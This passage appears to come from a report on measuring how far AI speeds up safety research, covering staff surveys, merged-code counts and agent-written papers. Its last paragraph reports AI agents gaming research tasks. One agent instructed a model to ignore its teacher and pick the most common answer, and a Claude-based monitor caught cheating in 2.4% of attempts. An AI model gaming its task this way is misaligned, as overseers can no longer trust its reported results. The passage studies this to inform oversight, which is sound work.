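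Surveys can estimate the multipliers more directly. In their August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to track how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Someone could ask safety researchers how much AI speeds them up, but people are bad at judging this. METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and wording, and partly because METR's earlier research had found such answers hard to calibrate.

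Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but can exaggerate gains in productivity. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain. Counts of safety papers have the same weakness now that AI agents can write them. Chen and colleagues' agents produced a short paper for each of 1,601 methods, more than the 1,282 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found at major conferences in all of 2025.

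Human headcount would still be useful for one part of the work, evaluating ideas. Anthropic expects this to replace proposing ideas as the bottleneck in alignment research, and its agents' behavior supports that expectation. One agent told the strong model to ignore the teacher and choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. In the later study, Chen and colleagues used another copy of Claude as the monitor and found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. The number of people with the ability and time to check such work would be a better indicator of the limits of automated safety research than the total number of safety staff.
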